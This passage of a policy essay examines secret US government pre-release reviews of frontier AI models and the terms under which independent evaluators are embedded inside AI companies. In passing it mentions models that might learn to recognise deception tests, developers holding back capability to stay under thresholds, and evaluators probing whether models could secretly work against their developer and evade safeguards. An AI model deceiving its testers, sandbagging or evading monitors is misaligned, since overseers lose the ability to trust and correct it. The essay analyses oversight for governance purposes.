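Soon afterwards, the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), describes a two-week gated rollout with no defined rule for when the government's review period began, what could extend it or what happened when it ended.

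Neither episode involved the order's voluntary framework, which officials had not yet finished. But both affect how voluntary it is, because a developer deciding whether to submit its next model knows that the government can take a model off the market with a letter. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

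### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official replied that the government was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

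The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. People briefed on the meetings described parts of it to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- It covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly.
- It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.
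- Reviewed models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review.

Leaving out open models is odd on security grounds, because they are the models a government cannot withdraw after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering including open models later.

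The leaks also included a sentence about limiting employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own employees, in which case the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month. But the order requires protection against insider risks when the government has access to a model, so the sentence may refer to government employees. Outsiders cannot tell which is meant without seeing the document. Either way, a developer may have been using the model internally for months before the review, because officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

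The framework gives the government insight into models without public accountability. Officials can learn what a model does before anyone else outside the company, and the participating companies know the rules. But the public cannot tell whether officials tested a model properly, ignored a bad result or held up one company's product to help another. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

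The reviewers have a conflict of interest, too. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA hacks foreign computers, so it may want a model that is dangerously good at hacking. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict over reactors.

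Advocates of both stricter and lighter regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter ones, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A Semafor columnist noted that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, but he thought the government had little to hide yet because it was still working out how to test AI. If he is right, the secrecy prevents outsiders from criticizing the method while it is still being developed, when their criticism would be most useful.

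### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She proposes judging any such scheme by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

1. **Which models are covered?** Some technical details should stay classified, but the government should publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA director decides. A developer should be able to predict the answer before it finishes training.
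2. **How long can the review last?** There should be a maximum period, after which the developer can release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons.
3. **Who gets early access?** In August about 100 organisations had it, with no published criteria for choosing them.
4. **How can a developer challenge a decision?** It should receive written reasons, redacted only where security requires, and be able to appeal to a different authority.
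5. **What will the public learn, and when?** At a minimum, the government should publish yearly figures on the models reviewed, the time taken and the outcomes, and give prompt notice of any restriction. Congress should get unclassified summaries.

Although the review is voluntary, the second and fourth questions matter in practice because developers have reason to fear what would happen if they ignored a review they disliked.

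De Mooy bases her answer to the first question on ordinary export control. For decades the government has published the thresholds at which its rules apply, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of a computer, while classifying its own methods of assessment. An exporter can look up whether a product needs a licence without learning how intelligence agencies would test it. She suggests that the government do the same for AI by publishing a threshold based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review, and keeping secret the tests that decide the result.

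The June directive was also an export control, but it had no such published threshold. She is therefore comparing the Anthropic shutdown with how export rules normally work, and by that standard it was an exception.

Companies design products to fall just below published thresholds. When the United States limited the performance of chips sold to China in 2022, Nvidia produced a slightly slower version that it could still sell there, and the government had to revise the rule a year later. An AI developer can likewise keep its training run below a computing threshold, or make the model more capable afterwards with further training that needs little computing power. De Mooy recognises this problem, and would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine and let officials update it. A secret threshold would be harder to evade deliberately, but developers could not plan to comply with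 it.

### Which details would help an attacker

The government has good reason to keep some details of these reviews secret. Its tests may include working attacks on real software, which a criminal could reuse. A developer that saw the test questions could train its model to score well or badly on them. Jailbreak instructions are dangerous until the developer fixes the vulnerability, and details of how the government stores borrowed models could help a thief steal them. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

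It is harder to decide whether to publish the exact score at which the NSA treats a model as covered. The score would not help anyone break into a computer, but a developer could use it to work out how much to hold back in testing to keep a model below it. The government could instead publish a description, such as "can break into a well-defended network without human help", and keep the score secret.

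Information about early access can be divided in a similar way. A full list of the organisations using an unreleased model might let a spy identify the one with the weakest security, but the criteria for access would reveal only who was eligible to apply.

I can't see how knowing that a review ends after 30 days, or how a developer can appeal, would help an attacker steal or misuse a model. The outcome is slightly more sensitive, because a notice that officials have restricted a model over a jailbreak reveals that the jailbreak exists. But the government could hardly hide the restriction from customers who had just lost access, and it could withhold the technical explanation until the developer had fixed the fault.

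Most of what De Mooy wants published would therefore cost little in security, just as the bomb project's housing costs would have in 1945.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official from the contract dispute with Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists their tasks, which include reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and recommending the government's role in overseeing AI.

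The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for that work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its recommendations are therefore due in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but that week they warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

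Companies may hesitate to share information with this group. Ferguson's agency was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate prosecutions involving AI and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The public would want investigators to hear about serious misconduct, but without a rule on how officials may use what a developer reports, a company's lawyers will probably advise it to report as little as it can.

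Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord on 3 December and agreed on dates for its first steps. The accord is a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside auditors. It places these obligations on the companies and would not reveal how the government reviews their models.

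### Leicht's argument about concentrated power

In *Locked Down*, an essay published the day after the White House meeting in August, Anton Leicht argues that security review tends to concentrate power even if nobody intends it to. He takes the risks of frontier AI seriously and thinks governments will inevitably demand more control over it, but he worries about which part of the government will get that control.

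He expects this to happen in small steps. Developers accept an informal request because refusing might provoke something worse. Once the NSA sees models first and has four weeks to examine them, its officials notice that they could intervene. They can delay a release without forbidding it, by testing slowly. When the important information becomes classified, the intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide, and critics without security clearances cannot prove them wrong.

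The early steps match what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, and two months later Trump put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of AI policy. The later steps are still a forecast. The Commerce Department did lift its directive after 18 days, and Clayton's group has civilian agency officials among its leaders.

Leicht's remedy is to divide the power of review. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to share it with the intelligence agencies, Congress to limit the executive, and outside evaluators to develop enough expertise that officials cannot claim a monopoly on it. He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those whose work involves both the developers and the defence agencies.

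Sharing an unreleased model creates a security risk, because each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal it. But a member of Congress doesn't need access to the model to check whether officials met their deadlines and followed their own criteria. Like the members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that person might be unable to tell voters the answer, so Leicht's proposal works best alongside the disclosures De Mooy wants.

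### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 269-page draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their risk frameworks and reports on their models, and to hire an independent organisation, licensed under a federal scheme, to audit their compliance. It would also establish CAISI in law, so a president could no longer abolish it without Congress. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

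These changes would give civilians and outside auditors some of the role Leicht wants for them. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". But the public cannot learn from a company's published framework how the NSA selects models or why a review took so long. De Mooy's questions would go unanswered unless a law also imposed disclosure duties on the reviewers.

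In July the two sponsors introduced the part about frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The main dispute is over state laws. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze on state rules (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

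Vedomosti reported in late November that Obernolte still hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but they will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes a bill normally needs, and Trump could veto it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that overriding a veto of a strong AI bill would be hard, but sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract enough votes from both parties.

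The secrecy of the federal review may end before a law passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties with the White House. The framework is unclassified, and a committee can subpoena it without the President's signature, although the White House could contest the demand.

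## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Federal officials who review a model under Trump's order can see it for up to 30 days, probably shortly before its release. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models, staff and records, so they could follow a model from the start of its training. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, but agreeing on what the evaluators may see and publish has been harder.

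### What an evaluator could learn

Outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, as Brundage (2026) and many co-authors wrote in January. One reason is that a published report usually describes only the finished model. Suppose a model fails a test for deception, and the developer trains it further until it passes. The report may mention only the pass, so a reader can't tell whether the extra training made the model more honest or taught it to recognise the test. An evaluator inside the company could run new tests on copies of the model saved before and after the extra training (checkpoints) and examine what the training rewarded.

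An evaluator could also examine models that the company never releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by employees, and use by customers. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but customers see only the last stage. An evaluator could check whether each review took place, what evidence the reviewers had, and whether managers overruled anyone.

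Some dangers come more from how a company works than from its model. One example is OpenAI's decision to let its tests continue after the June alarm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research institute GovAI published in September 2026, argues that evaluators inside a company can assess such risks more deeply.

Employees' doubts seldom appear in a company's published reports. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September that senior employees at AI companies tend to be more worried than junior ones, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. The public can't tell from his remark what the senior employees have seen, but an evaluator working inside the company could ask them.

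### The September pledges and the White House accord

In June Amodei called for a law requiring qualified outsiders to test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). According to the news agency ANI, his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, and committed Anthropic to the first of these on its own. That step needed no law, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

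Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. Amodei wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An assessor who can report only to the company is in practice a consultant, so the right to publish matters a great deal.

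On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord with Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board.

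A board committee can demand documents that managers would rather not show an outsider. But directors answer to the company's owners, and OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, so this provision may change little at OpenAI.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing". A company that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment but no penalty. In a letter to the Senate two weeks before the signing, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted Congress to make audits compulsory.

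### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were unsettled, and it was discussing pilot projects with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

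Evaluators had to negotiate for the freedom to publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide their own conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. That right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of no editorial control. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

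OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
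| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | It will examine one run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | It can't give the public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

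Apollo has the best publication terms of any evaluator Mowshowitz describes. Its six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something employees said. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI from false accusations, but it makes staff dissent the hardest kind of evidence to publish.

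Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but he doesn't think they keep Altman's promise. The evaluators are there for short pilots, can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, which asks for much less than Altman had pledged.

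By October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the accusation may make employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

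### A proposal for federal examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy proposal from November, would place government examiners inside AI companies. It has no named author, so readers have to judge it without knowing who would gain from it.

The proposal starts with a published scale of hazard levels, which federal scientific, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to write. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would set the safeguards required at each level. The proposal borrows this idea from biosafety levels for laboratories and from the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. A nuclear facility is in category 1 if an accident could have serious effects beyond the site, and in category 3 if the effects would stay local.

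The nuclear category depends largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which an inspector can measure. A model's hazard level would have to depend on tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from such tests. A common scale would still help outsiders compare companies, because each developer currently defines its own danger levels.

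Under the proposal, a team of federal examiners would work inside each company developing the most advanced AI, with full access to its facilities and models. The examiners would review safeguards while the company was still building a model. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

The proposal's introduction promises "real consequences" for companies that hide known risks, but its detailed provisions on this concern AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Defence contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their tests and significant incidents. A company that knowingly concealed a serious risk could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm. A developer with no defence contracts might escape these penalties, as might a contractor whose concealment had not yet caused harm. A penalty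 for concealment itself would do more to encourage early warnings.

The proposal models its examiners on the federal inspectors who already work inside large banks and nuclear power plants. It also contrasts AI developers, which police their own safety, with weapons makers. The Defense Contract Management Agency stations staff in weapons factories to oversee the work. Its staff have influence because the government is the customer and can refuse a delivery. But their presence does not guarantee quality. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general examined companies building the F-35 fighter, recorded 363 findings, and concluded that the agency had not overseen the contractors well enough.

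Defence contracts also bind only the companies that choose to sign them. Most of the leading developers' customers are not military, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February. A bill described by Senator Gillibrand's office would still use defence contracts to require reports. Frontier AI contractors would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about a security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour. This is stricter than the state laws' rule on stolen weights, but the reports would go only to the Pentagon.

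Bank supervision is a closer match because it doesn't depend on the government being a customer. Federal examiners work at the largest American banks year-round and can demand records and question staff. A bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts that were not among the largest there. The closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, but did not grow more slowly.

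This is good evidence that examiners can reduce risk without ruining a business, although the economists worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks. The evidence concerns ordinary lending risk, and economists can't measure examiners' effect on rare disasters nearly as well.

### Capture by the host company

An examiner who works beside a company's staff every day may begin to think as they do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. In his confidential 2009 report, Beim wrote that examiners deferred too much to the banks and that their colleagues were afraid to speak up. The banks had not hired these examiners and could not fire them, whereas an evaluator who hopes an AI company will invite it back has more reason to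 defer.

The usual safeguards are to rotate examiners between companies and restrict where they can work afterward. Federal law bars senior bank examiners from taking a job at a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave the government. These rules reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but Beim's findings suggest they would not be enough, because much of the deference came from the supervisors' own office culture. A second team could re-examine some of the evidence and catch problems that the first team had learned to excuse.

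Two measures that AI companies have discussed to prevent leaks could make capture worse. According to Reuters, employees might watch the evaluators work, and evaluators might be barred from working at more than one company at a time. Employees will be less candid if a colleague is listening. An evaluator who sees only one company has nothing to compare it with, and may mistake its habits for normal practice.

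### Paying for the work

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to be the kind of arrangement they meant. A notorious example from accounting is the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for consulting and other work than for the audit.

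Barring evaluators from other business with an AI company doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by the fee for the evaluation itself. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports what happened when the researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors had routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. The new rules made them about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less.

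The researchers made these changes at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the payment. They were also measuring things such as smoke, which a second inspector can measure with comparable results. But a similar fund for AI would be easy to set up with a levy on every frontier developer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, already pays its examiners with fees from the banks.

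### Too few experts, and the risk of leaks

Only a handful of small organisations do this work. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The government is also short-staffed and has to compete with AI companies' salaries. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI well, and that assessments are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex.

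Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Licensing can exclude incompetent firms, but it won't train evaluators, and a licence has little value unless someone checks the holder's work. A 2016 study of financial auditing by Phillip Lamoreaux offers some support for such checks. It compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and found that those the American audit regulator could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail.

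Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited launch, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Outsiders could misuse an evaluator's access in the same way.

Evaluators don't need to take any material away from the company. They can work on its computers, which record everything they open, and run tests without being able to copy the weights. The law can also punish leaks, as it does when a bank examiner reveals the names of a bank's borrowers without permission. Logs and penalties wouldn't stop a determined spy, but they would inhibit candour less than having a company employee sit in on every interview.

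### Findings that never reach the public

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors did not know about them because such findings are confidential by law. The Federal Reserve published them only after the collapse, in a review where it also blamed its own staff for acting too slowly. The examiners had found many of the problems, but this did not help the public or save the bank.

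Bank examiners have a reason to keep their findings secret that AI evaluators don't have. If examiners announced that a bank was weak, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and destroy a bank that could have recovered. A dangerous AI model doesn't become more dangerous when customers stop using it. Developers can still claim trade secrets, and some details would help attackers, but neither justifies hiding the fact that an evaluator found a serious problem.

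Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verifiers would alert the commerce secretary to a catastrophic risk, and the secretary could restrict the model (Mother Jones, *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act*, 2026). The warning would then reach someone with the power to act, which no voluntary agreement can ensure. A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell released in October would also require developers to give qualified testers the access they need and to disclose material risks (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The anonymous November proposal provides for publishing the hazard levels but not the examiners' findings.

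### Minimum terms

Companies could agree to some of the following terms voluntarily, but it would take a law to stop them from withdrawing when a finding hurt. An evaluator would serve the public as well as the company if:

1. A public body assigned the evaluator and paid it from a levy on all frontier developers. A company could object to a conflict of interest, but could not remove an evaluator over its findings.
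2. The evaluator chose what to examine, including unreleased models, earlier checkpoints, failed tests, incident logs and the records of safety reviews.
3. Employees could speak to the evaluator alone, with legal protection against retaliation.
4. The evaluator did no other business with the company, stayed long enough to follow a model from training into use, and then made way for a different team.
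5. On finding a serious danger, the evaluator had to report it within days to an agency with the power to act, without first asking the company.
6. The evaluator published its conclusions at least once a year, including whether the company had followed its own safety framework and what the evaluator had been unable to check. The company could propose redactions, but an official who had read the full text would decide on them.
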